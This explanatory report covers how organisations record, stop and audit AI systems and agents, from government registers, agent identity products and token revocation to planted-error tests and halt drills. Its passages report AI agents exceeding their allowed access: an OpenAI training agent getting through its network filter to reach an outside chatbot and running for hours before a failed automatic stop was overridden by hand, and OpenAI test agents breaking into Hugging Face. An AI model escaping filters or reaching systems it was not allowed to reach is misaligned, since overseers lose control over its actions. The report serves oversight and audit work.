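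Coverage was poor in the first year of the compulsory regime. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025, from a government with dozens of departments and agencies.

### The Netherlands: "human intervention"

The Dutch government opened a national algorithm register in December 2022. Municipalities, ministries and other public bodies contribute to it. It includes simple rule-based software as well as AI. Its oversight field, "Menselijke tussenkomst" ("human intervention"), is free text.

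Amsterdam's register describes the human review in its automated parking checks. Cars with cameras scan number plates, and software checks whether each driver has paid or holds a permit. If it finds no payment or permit, an employee looks at the images for an explanation, such as a driver unloading goods, before the city issues a fine. Employees don't review the far larger number of cars that the software clears. The description leaves out who could halt the scanning.

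The Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 central government organisations for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). They reported 433 AI systems, of which only about 5 percent were in the government's register. Many of the others were experiments or internal tools, and registration was not yet a legal duty, so leaving a system out was not necessarily a breach.

### Canada: the details are in another document

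Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025, listing more than 400 systems from 42 organisations. The register gives only an overview of each system. Details of human involvement are in the algorithmic impact assessments that departments complete under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making.

The Canadian government's assessment is a scored questionnaire that places a system at one of four impact levels. A system at either of the two lower levels may make decisions without direct human involvement, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher levels. Canada therefore links the oversight model to the level of risk, which neither the American nor the British template does.

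Departments also answer the question "Will the system enable human override of system decisions?" A "yes" earns mitigation points, and a department with enough of these points can deduct 15 percent from the system's impact score. By promising that staff can override the system, a department could therefore help it qualify for a lower impact level, with lighter oversight. The question does not cover stopping the system. For the higher levels, the directive requires a contingency plan in case the system is unavailable, and this plan would also help if the system were stopped deliberately.

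For example, the immigration department's assessment covers a system that triages temporary visa applications and can automatically approve the eligibility of straightforward ones. An officer still decides whether the applicant is admissible, and the system never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal. On its own, the system can therefore only favour the applicant, the reverse of the car insurer's system in Fabric's repository.

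In 2024, researchers at Western University in Ontario compiled their own register of government automation and found about 300 tools. The government had published fewer than 20 assessments at the time, though many of the tools did not need one because they did not make decisions about individuals. The federal register has since made the public list of systems much more complete, but descriptions of how people supervise them are still lacking.

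### The four schemes compared

The table shows what each template requires. An individual entry may volunteer more.

| Fact | United States (2025 form) | Britain | Netherlands | Canada (impact assessment) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight model | No | In free text | In free text | Partly, through the impact level and questions on human involvement |
| Named role | No, only a contact address | Senior responsible owner | No, only contact details | The person who completed the assessment |
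| Stop mechanism | Partly, through the fail-safe question | No | No | No, only override |
| Restart rule | No | No | No | No |
| Date of last halt test | No | No | No | No |

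## How are AI agents recorded?

Government registers work best when an agency decides to adopt a system, deploys it and then fills in a form. But organizations often start using AI agents without such a decision. An employee can build one from a template without writing code, and connect it to the company's customer records, in an afternoon. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), warns of "agent sprawl", in which agents multiply without central management.

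Agents are also hard to describe, even once found. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, writes and runs software on the user's computer. In its planning mode it works much like a chatbot, but if the user switches on automatic approval, it can take many steps without asking. An inventory that lists only the product's name can't show which setting applies.

Several companies usually share control of an agent. One supplies the model, another runs the platform where customers build agents, and the deployer chooses the instructions and the data. The deployer cannot inspect the model, and the platform company cannot foresee every way its customers will use the platform, so neither could complete an inventory entry alone.

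### The AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 prominent agents from the outside. It appeared in February 2026 and describes the agents as they were on 31 December 2025. It has 45 fields for each agent, including price, the developer's legal name, approval rules and stop controls. Twelve of the agents are chat applications with tools, five mainly operate a browser or a device, and 13 are enterprise platforms for automating business tasks.

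The team used language models to search for candidates, found 95, and kept those that met its criteria for autonomy, impact and availability. For instance, an agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own and to change something in its environment. The Index leaves out agents for a single field, such as legal research, and agents that companies build for internal use. The retailer's refund agent would therefore not appear in it, although the platform it is built on might.

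Seven of the nine authors filled in the fields. Each took a category of fields rather than a set of agents, and at least one colleague reviewed every entry. They used public information such as documentation, websites and demos, and ran no experiments, so the Index can show that a developer documents a stop button, but not that the button works. The team gave companies four weeks to correct their entries. By publication, 23 percent had responded in some form, and only four of the 30 had made substantive comments.

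Annotators for the *2025 AI Agent Index* wrote "None found" when they found no public information about a feature and "None" when they confirmed that it was absent. A buyer who reads "None found" under stop controls should ask the developer, whereas "None" is a reason to look for another product or another way to stop the agent. The overview chart in the conference version obscures this distinction by giving both values the same colour. Organisations could use the two values in their own inventories, where a blank stop field may mean either that no stop exists or that nobody has looked for one.

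Staufer and colleagues found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Gaps were much more common in safety, evaluation and social impact, where 135 of 240 fields were empty.

The AI Agent Index website still lists the 2025 edition as the latest, so the entries are almost a year old. They are difficult to compare with the 2024 edition because that edition covered more systems in less depth and only nine of its fields were kept unchanged, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*.

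### Approval and stopping in the Index

Developers mostly require user approval only for risky steps. Three command-line agents ask for confirmation before they edit files or run commands, and four browser agents ask only before steps such as logging in or paying. Five agents offer a live "watch mode" for critical actions. By contrast, users of five agents, including Perplexity's Comet browser, cannot easily intervene between sending a request and getting the result.

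Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others act autonomously but have no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. Staufer and colleagues do not explain the other six. The field may hardly apply to some of them, since it was meant mainly for agents that run continuously or start on a trigger.

A customer may still be able to stop those four agents despite the missing documentation, either with a button that the public pages don't mention or by cutting off the agent's access to its tools. Documented stops can also lack detail. The Claude Code entry is one sentence, which states that the user can pause or stop the agent at any time. An IT department could not learn from it how to stop the agent on 300 employees' laptops.

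On some enterprise platforms, the only options are to stop all agents or withdraw the deployment. Suppose a company runs twelve agents on such a platform and one begins sending wrong invoices. Stopping it may also stop the agent that answers customers, and a manager who knows this may wait too long to act.

The Index's autonomy levels do not establish whether an agent has a stop mechanism. They come from Feng and colleagues' five user roles. The top level in that scheme includes an emergency off switch, but the Index's annotation guide describes the same level as having "no means for user involvement".

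### HubSpot Breeze before and after deployment

HubSpot, which sells software for managing customer relations, lets businesses build Breeze agents by filling in templates. Staufer and colleagues rate the agents at levels 1 to 3 while a person is configuring them, and at level 5 once they are deployed with automatic triggers, such as a change in a database. Approval is required by default when someone sets up an action, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without it.

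For example, a sales manager builds an agent to correct customer records and approves each change while testing it on ten records. A week later, the agent starts by itself whenever a record changes, including at night. If the manager completed the inventory entry on the day of the test, the description "in the loop" is no longer accurate. The entry should describe how the agent runs in deployment, state whether the approval setting is on, and name the role that may change that setting.

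Breeze also shows how control is divided. It runs only on OpenAI's models and selects among them automatically, HubSpot operates the platform, and the customer sets the agent's tools and triggers. Tool permissions and user roles are the main limits on a Breeze agent, so removing its permissions is probably the customer's best way to halt it. Whoever writes the entry should test this before recording it.

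### Registering agents by their accounts

An agent needs some kind of account before it can open a company database or send an email, so firms that sell account-management software now offer registers of agents too. Microsoft's product, Entra Agent ID, can give each agent an identity with its own number. According to Microsoft, the record shows the agent's name, description, status, owners, sponsors, permissions and sign-in logs.

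Microsoft requires every agent identity to have at least one sponsor, usually a manager or team lead, who is responsible for the agent's purpose and decides whether the business still needs it. An owner, who manages the technical settings, is optional. Sponsors can disable their agents themselves through an ordinary employee portal, so they have both stop authority and a form of stop capacity, unlike the retailer's head of customer service, who had to wait for an engineer.

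Restarting an agent is meant to be harder than stopping it. *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that the wording from September doesn't let sponsors re-enable an agent; they must ask an owner or administrator. However, the preceding paragraph in the documentation still lists "enabling" among the sponsor's powers, so an organisation should test what its sponsors can do.

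An agent's sponsor field can be filled in even when nobody feels responsible for the agent. An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, and if one of them is a group, every member has a sponsor's rights. When a sponsor leaves the organisation, the role passes automatically to that person's manager, who may never have heard of the agent. Administrators can set up an automatic email about the change.

Microsoft does not list the oversight model, the halt time or the fallback service among the things the record shows. A company still needs an inventory entry for those, which it can link to the record using the agent's number.

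The register is also incomplete. Microsoft explains that Entra's view covers only agents with an Entra identity. A fuller list is in another product, Agent 365, which took over the registry on 1 May 2026, according to *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365*. Agent 365 also identifies agents whose creators have left the organisation, as Microsoft notes. Microsoft is adding agents that employees run on their own Windows machines, starting with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant (Microsoft, 2026). An agent on a private laptop that the company does not manage would probably be missing from both products.

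### What disabling an identity leaves running

Disabling an identity takes effect at the agent's tool connections, one of Perez's six stop points. Microsoft describes this as blocking sign-ins, not ending the agent's program, so the program presumably keeps running and can still use any password that Entra does not manage.

Even the block on sign-ins takes time to take full effect. An agent that signs in receives a token, a digital pass that other services accept for a limited period. Microsoft's *Deactivate an app registration*, which covers ordinary applications, warns that deactivation prevents new tokens but leaves existing ones valid until they expire. Tokens normally expire after 60 to 90 minutes, according to Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026).

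That delay could cost the retailer €12,000 to €18,000, compared with €5,000 for the whole 25-minute fault in the earlier example. Its agent pays 400 refunds an hour at an average of €30. If the engineer disabled the agent's identity just after it had received a new token, and the payment system accepted that token until it expired, the agent could pay another 400 to 600 refunds. An entry that gives two minutes for executing the halt would be badly wrong.

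Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) explains that some Microsoft 365 services can recheck access in near real time. Collab365 reports that this can cut off access within minutes, but only for supported applications and only to Microsoft Graph, the gateway to data in Microsoft's services. It would not cut off access to another supplier's payment system.

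Okta, which also sells account-management software, has the same problem. Okta (2026) advertises an "instant kill switch" that prevents new token requests. In an undated support article, Okta says an administrator must manually disable the agent's record, its linked application and the associated authorization server. Existing tokens keep working unless somebody revokes them. When the article was written, Okta had no automatic trigger and advised customers to set up alerts and keep written instructions.

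In Entra, an administrator can choose how widely to apply the block:

| What the administrator blocks | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| One agent identity | New sign-ins by that agent | Other agents built from the same blueprint (template) |
| A blueprint | New sign-ins by all its agents, and the creation of more | Agents from other blueprints |
| All agent identities, by policy | New sign-ins by every agent identity | Older agents registered as ordinary applications, and agents acting through user accounts unless another policy covers them |

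The choice matters if someone has stolen an agent's credentials. Microsoft stores them on the blueprint, so the thief could still obtain tokens for the other agents after one is disabled.

Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains how to block every agent. The steps end with a policy in "report-only" mode, which lets administrators see the policy's likely impact before they enforce it. This is sensible for testing, but someone who followed the steps exactly in an emergency would not stop any agents. Microsoft also warns that a general block may push teams to build agents with ordinary application identities, which are harder to spot.

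### Singapore's checkpoints and chains of responsibility

IMDA's framework covers both approval and registration. The government launched it on 22 January 2026, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, and IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. It is guidance for organisations that deploy agents. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, so it recommends checkpoints where an agent must wait for approval:

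- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently or making a payment
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- limits that users set themselves, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount

Dayos, an automation company, takes a similar approach to its internal IT requests, with a different oversight model for each type. Its agent handles 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. This account comes from Dayos and includes no error rates.

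An inventory entry that lists approval as required should state how long an approval lasts. In Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval to run a command can be permanent for that project or command. A developer may therefore approve a command once and never be asked about it again, unless the software flags a later version as suspicious. The entry should also state what enforces the approval requirement, since IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its written instructions.

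IMDA recommends tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions, and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers approve everything or that the agent is usually right. IMDA also suggests that the system refuse an action by default when no supervisor can be reached. The retailer's agent does something similar by queuing requests overnight.

IMDA divides responsibilities among senior decision makers, product teams, cybersecurity teams and users. It also says organisations should settle obligations with outside suppliers by contract. IMDA calls for procedures to take malfunctioning agents offline, but its illustrative list of responsibilities does not assign that decision to any of the four groups. A company that copied the list into its own policy would still have to choose who holds stop authority.

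IMDA also wants each agent to have a unique identity in a central catalogue, tied to "a supervising agent, a human user, or an organisational department". Of these, only the human user is a person staff can phone. If an agent's entry names another agent as its supervisor, the catalogue should let readers follow the chain of supervisors to a person.

### Identifiers that outsiders can read

An internal register does not help a website owner when an unknown agent floods the site with requests. Seven of the 30 agents in the Index publish stable technical details that let websites recognise them, while six present themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically. The website can check each signature against a key that OpenAI publishes. A valid signature shows that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, so the owner at least knows which company to contact.

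*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session. People who deal with an instance could use its identifier to look up information about it, including whom to contact if it malfunctions and somebody needs to shut it down. This would in effect give outsiders access to part of the inventory entry.

Such identifiers are hard to design for agents. IMDA says that existing identity systems generally assume a single individual with fixed permissions, but an agent may act for several people with different permissions or create other agents to help it. If a purchasing agent creates five helpers that exist for two minutes each, someone has to decide whether each helper needs its own identifier and who is responsible for it. IMDA points to work by OpenID and the Cloud Security Alliance on these problems,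 including permissions that change with the task.

Identifiers also depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the agent. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, four days passed before OpenAI traced the break-in to its own test. Signed requests might have shortened that time, but only if the agents had kept sending traffic through the signing software.

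## How can an auditor check that the record is true?

An inventory entry alone doesn't show whether it is true. An auditor can check it in six ways, ranging from an afternoon's reading to halting and restarting the live system. The example here is the invented entry for the retailer's refund agent. According to that entry, a clerk approves every refund above €200, a supervisor watches the smaller refunds, and the retailer can halt the agent in 25 minutes.

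### Reading the documents and asking the people

The easiest test is to compare the entry with other documents, such as the duty rota, the contract with the model's provider and the log of software changes. If the rota has no payments engineer on Sundays, the 25 minutes can't be right on Sundays. If the change log shows a new model version in November but nobody has reviewed the entry since October, the retailer has broken its own rule. Agreement between the documents proves much less than a contradiction does, because one person may have written them all in the week before the audit.

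Interviews show whether the named people know their duties under the entry. The auditor should see the head of customer service and the payments engineer separately and ask each of them who decides to stop the agent. If each names the other, the entry is wrong in practice, even if it matches the policy. The auditor should also ask deputies and night staff the same questions, since ISACA's poll suggests that many professionals would struggle to answer them. But an interview can't establish how people will behave under pressure. A supervisor may sincerely promise to report a fault at once, then wait an hour because the last alarm was false.

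### Comparing the list with what is running

An auditor who only reads entries and interviews the people named in them will never find a system that nobody listed. To find unlisted systems, the auditor picks systems that appear in accounts, invoices and network traffic and looks for their entries in the inventory. The auditor also picks entries from the inventory and asks to see each system running, which exposes entries for systems that no longer exist.

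For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO auditors checked the AI inventory of the US tax agency, the IRS, which listed 126 active use cases. They looked for empty fields, possible duplicates and dates in an impossible order. Where they had technical documents, they compared them with the business units named in the entries. To find omissions, they searched IRS documents, including some from related GAO audits, and asked the procurement office how it identified AI in purchases. Purchasing was a sensible place to look because about 80 percent of the listed use cases involved contracts.

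GAO also found that 43 use cases begun before August 2022, when the IRS first published an inventory, did not reach the internal list until 2023 or later. A tool for spotting possible insider threats, begun in November 2022, was not listed until June 2025. Officials blamed some of the delays on changing rules about what to include. The IRS had also marked 14 use cases as temporarily paused, a label that the federal reporting form lacks. An auditor can easily test this label by checking the logs, because a paused system should produce no new entries.

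An auditor can also use two independent searches to estimate roughly how many systems both have missed. Suppose the retailer's inventory lists 40 AI systems, and a search of its accounts finds 30, of which 24 are in the inventory. The inventory covers 80 percent of the systems that the search found. If it covers 80 percent of all systems, the total is 40 divided by 0.8, or 50. The search found six of the ten systems missing from the inventory, so about four are in neither. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same systems, such as an AI tool on an employee's private account.

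GAO conducted its audit from April 2024 to March 2026 but did not verify all the content of every entry. The audit's objectives also did not include checking whether anyone could stop a system.

### What the logs can show

Logs record what overseers did, which may differ from what they say they do. At the retailer, the auditor could draw a random sample of 300 approvals above €200, including evenings and weekends, and look at how long each request was open on the clerk's screen. The auditor should then process a few requests personally to learn how long a proper check takes. If a proper check takes two minutes and clerks approve half the requests within five seconds, they cannot be checking those requests properly. A long review time is weaker evidence, since a clerk may have left a request open while doing something else.

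A log may also leave out what the reviewer could see. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a discussion on a European Commission forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can probably show that the override happened, but it may not be able to show which model version made the recommendation, what confidence score the clinician saw, or whether there was still time to intervene. Another participant, Royce Priem, replied that some of these facts are lost unless the system records them at the time. This is a real problem for auditors, though Phiri is also promoting what sounds like a commercial framework for such records.

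The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, is easy to calculate and hard to interpret. In each of these three invented cases, reviewers override 200 of 10,000 outputs, or 2 percent:

| Situation | Wrong outputs | Caught | Missed | Correct outputs overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good system, careful reviewers | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor system, inattentive reviewers | 2,000 | 200 | 1,800 | 0 |
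| Good system, confused reviewers | 200 | 20 | 180 | 180 |

The override rate depends on three quantities. If *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they override by mistake, then:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The auditor cannot work out three unknown numbers from one observed number. Having experts recheck a sample of approved cases would help the auditor estimate how many errors got through. But errors may be rare, so a useful sample could need thousands of cases, and for some decisions nobody ever learns the right answer.

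### Planting known errors

The auditor can measure *c* directly by inserting cases known to be wrong. At the retailer, these might be 40 refund requests above €200 in which the customer returned nothing, returned a different product or asked for more than the purchase price. AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, wants deliberate errors kept out of live operation, so the retailer could run the test in a copy of the system. If it accepts some risk, it could instead send the requests to the live system from customer accounts it owns, so that any refund approved by mistake returns to the retailer.

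Suppose the clerks catch 28 of the 40. Their catch rate in the test is 70 percent, but with another 40 errors they might have caught 25 or 31. A 95 percent confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the auditor repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the clerks' true catch rate. One common method, the Wilson interval, uses the observed share *p*, the number of planted errors *n* and the constant *z* = 1.96:

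(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 40, this becomes (0.748 ± 0.150) ÷ 1.096, or about 55 to 82 percent.

If the retailer requires its clerks to catch at least half of all errors, they have passed. If it requires 80 percent, the result suggests that they fall short but does not firmly establish it. The retailer should therefore set the standard before the test, when nobody knows which one the clerks would meet. Planting four times as many errors would roughly halve the width of the interval, so catching 112 out of 160 would give about 62 to 77 percent. Even if the clerks caught all 40 out of 40, the lower limit would be 91 percent, so they might still miss one error in eleven.

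The calculation assumes that every planted error has the same chance of being caught, independently of the others. Suppose four clerks received ten errors each and caught ten, nine, eight and one. The total is still 28, but one clerk missed nine of the 12 uncaught errors. That clerk may be new, badly trained or working the busiest shift. The auditor also has to count the sound requests the clerks refused, because clerks who refused everything would catch all 40 errors.

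An auditor can combine the catch rate with the override rate to estimate how many errors the clerks missed. Suppose clerks refused 200 of last year's 10,000 large refunds, all of them correctly. If they catch 70 percent of errors, there were about 286 errors, and the clerks missed 86. At €300 each, those mistakes cost about €26,000. Given the confidence interval for the catch rate, the number of missed errors could be anywhere from roughly 45 to 165.

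All this depends on planted errors being about as hard to spot as real ones, and that is difficult to arrange. Auditors can plant only the mistakes they think of, and a real fault may be one nobody has thought of. Planting 40 errors in one afternoon would also make errors unusually common, and the clerks might notice. Spreading them over two months would be more realistic, provided the clerks know that tests take place but not when.

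### Running a halt drill through to restart

A clerk who catches every planted error may still have no idea how to stop the agent. For that, the retailer needs a drill:

1. On a Saturday evening, the auditor sends the agent small refund requests for goods that nobody returned, again from accounts that the retailer owns, and starts the clock.
2. The supervisor notices the false refunds and calls the head of customer service. The auditor has asked the head not to answer, so the supervisor must find the deputy.
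3. The deputy orders the halt, and the engineer on call withdraws the agent's access to the payment system.
4. The auditor keeps sending requests for 90 minutes, in case the payment system still accepts an old access token.
5. Staff mark every request as paid or unpaid. Clerks take over, and the auditor counts whether they really process 60 an hour.
6. The people authorised to restart the agent test it on 100 past requests and switch it back on.

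The last step would fail because the retailer's entry names a deputy who can order a halt, but requires the head of customer service in person, together with the engineer, for a restart. With the head out of reach, the retailer could stop its refunds, but nobody would be entitled to resume them. A reader could have spotted this in the entry, but it is easy to miss until someone has to say who can order the restart.

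If the drill takes 41 minutes, that figure should replace the 25 in the entry, though one drill covers only one fault on one evening. Detection is the hardest part to test fairly, because a supervisor who knows a drill is coming will watch more closely than usual. The retailer could also rehearse on a copy of the system, which is safer but doesn't test the live connections.

Drills carry their own risks. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order against a brokerage firm, describes a disaster-recovery test that the firm ran one weekend in October 2011. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still using the test data to produce price quotes, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. A drill should therefore include the restart, and somebody should be assigned to remove the test cases.

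### Thirty-five seconds and two and a half hours

A real incident can serve as an unplanned drill. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training got through a gap in its network filter and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports the times from the company's incident report. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the training run to stop automatically, but it did not. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, so the halt time was roughly two hours and 42 minutes from the first successful query.

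On 18 November, OpenAI set out its safety measures for research, internal use and public release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞, these include a 35-second stop for research jobs and an automatic stop when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the halt system, which connects to every research job in which a model produces output. OpenAI built the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if Control Room itself goes down.

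An auditor could test each of these claims on a harmless job. Switching off Control Room should stop the job's output, and letting a test model reach a dummy website should trigger the automatic stop, the kind of mechanism that failed in September. The auditor would also need to know whether 35 seconds is an average or the longest time measured, and over how many trials. Even a reliable 35 seconds would have saved little time in September if most of the two and a half hours was spent working out what to do.

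Stan reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on 18 September 2026 telling state officials to work towards a kill switch for the most powerful models and check regularly that it works. Those checks will be harder than the retailer's drill, because a large model may run in data centres around the world, including some its developer does not control.

### How trading firms do it

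Trading firms have had to check their stop arrangements for years. The EU's rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). Article 12 requires "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders at every trading venue it is connected to.

Article 2 requires a firm's compliance staff to have either direct access to the kill functionality or contact "at all times" with the people who have that access. They must also be able to contact whoever is responsible for each trading system or algorithm. An auditor can check this by telephoning in the middle of the night.

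For each order it has sent to a venue, the firm must also be able to identify the algorithm responsible and the trader, trading desk or client behind it. Otherwise, it might have to cancel every order to be sure of cancelling the faulty ones. The retailer could likewise tag every payment with the agent's identity, the model version and the name of any clerk who approved it. Under Article 5, trading firms also record when each material software change was made, what it was, who made it and who approved it.

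Every year, the firm assesses its own algorithms, governance and continuity plans. Its risk managers write a validation report, its internal auditors (if it has them) check the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies. The Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, has a template for this self-assessment that goes through the regulation article by article, including kill functionality.

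The yearly assessment includes stress tests of the trading systems and of controls such as the kill functionality. Firms run these tests at twice the highest message count and trading volume of the past six months. The tests show whether the systems and controls can handle that load, which is only part of what a halt drill covers. They must not affect live trading, so they can miss faults that exist only on the live servers.

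### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's largest failure began in late July 2012, when the firm installed new code on the router that sent its orders to the market. A technician failed to copy the code to one of eight live servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter originally stopped Power Peg once it had filled a customer's order, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the function.

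When the market opened on 1 August, 212 small customer orders activated Power Peg, and the server kept sending orders to the market long after those customer orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares. It lost more than $460 million.

Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw unusual positions building on a monitoring screen that did not display the firm's own limits. Technicians tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg there too.

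The SEC found that Knight lacked procedures that might have prevented or shortened the failure. It had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the new code, no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident. In particular, technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Without admitting or denying the findings, Knight agreed to pay $12 million (SEC, 2013) and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

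Knight had carried out reviews before the failure. In its first compliance assessment, the firm mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Nobody asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned, so the most important missing control never came up. Staff later disagreed about whether some written procedures required them to evaluate controls or only to note that they existed. The firm's description of its controls also left out important trading systems for months.

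The kill functionality the EU now requires would have only partly helped Knight, because cancelling unexecuted orders does not reverse completed trades or, by itself, stop a server from sending new orders. Article 5 addresses the second problem separately by requiring firms to use development and testing methods that ensure they can switch off an algorithm where necessary, though someone at Knight would still have had to decide to do so.

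### What AI audits have covered so far

Audits of AI in government have mostly checked paperwork. In its 2023 audit of 23 federal agencies, GAO found that ten had met all their AI requirements, which included preparing an inventory and planning its updates. Twelve had met some, and one was exempt. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), GAO had made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, which had implemented only four by July 2025. GAO's 2021 framework gives auditors questions and procedures on governance, data, performance and monitoring, which could support deeper tests.

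Sometimes too few records survive to explain a failure. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Small Business Administration officials could not say why the agency had published no AI inventory before March 2026. They cited missing documentation and staff turnover. The agency had paused its AI use in March 2025, with only seven early projects exempt, and was still revising its policies in April 2026. Officials did say that AI use could restart once the revised policies were complete.

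The Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine algorithms against requirements in areas such as governance, data, privacy and security for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022), and six fell short. This kind of audit can establish whether an organisation controls a particular algorithm, but a drill would still be needed to find out how fast anybody can stop it.

Companies can also hire a certifier to audit them against ISO/IEC 42001. The certifier first reads the company's documents, then visits and samples evidence that staff follow them. It checks policies, assigned roles, risk assessments and the company's own internal audits, among other things. The certifier then returns every year, and the certificate normally needs full renewal after three years. A certificate can cover only part of a company, and the company may leave out some of the standard's listed controls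 if it justifies this. The auditor of a single system should therefore ask for the certificate's scope and the list of controls the company included. If both cover the refund agent, the retailer probably has a process for managing it, but the certifier may never have watched anyone switch the agent off.

The largest American developers have promised external audits too. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 as a set of voluntary safety commitments by six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed in December:

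| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim for an independent board committee to review compliance |

The controls are meant to ensure that models do not access digital systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That would cover an escape like the one in September. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and "monitor model safety" could mean anything from reading policies to measuring how long a halt takes. A timed halt would be much more useful to a customer like the retailer, whose agent depends on an outside model.

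### Can records become a shield?

One serious objection is that these records protect the organisation more than the public. After an accident, a company can produce its inventory, its policies and the name of the overseer, and argue that it did everything properly. Green criticises oversight policies for lending legitimacy to faulty algorithms, and the same criticism applies to the records.

Knight's documents support part of this objection. In March 2012, five months before the failure, its chief executive signed a certificate about the firm's trading controls after receiving a report with similar statements from eight senior employees. All nine believed that the firm complied with the rule. Because of a drafting error, the certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply, and nobody noticed. The paperwork reassured the people responsible for the controls, but it did not protect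 the firm afterwards, because the SEC treated the defective certificate and the incomplete description of controls as violations in themselves.

A company that has recorded a catch rate of 28 out of 40, or a halt that took 41 minutes, cannot easily claim later that its oversight was sound. That gives it a reason not to test. Its lawyers may worry that a failed drill will come up in court, and its managers can make a test easier by choosing errors that are easy to spot or running it on a quiet afternoon. European trading firms must assess themselves every year and fix the problems they find, so they have less freedom to avoid bad results than the retailer, which has no such duty for its refund agent.

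Test results can also lead to unfair blame for the people with the least control. Before anyone blames the clerk who caught one error in ten, the auditor should find out whether that clerk had the same training, information and time as the other three. If the clerk was handling twice as many requests, the retailer should correct the staffing and run the test again. The inventory should include both the failed result and the new one, with their dates and a note of what changed between the tests.
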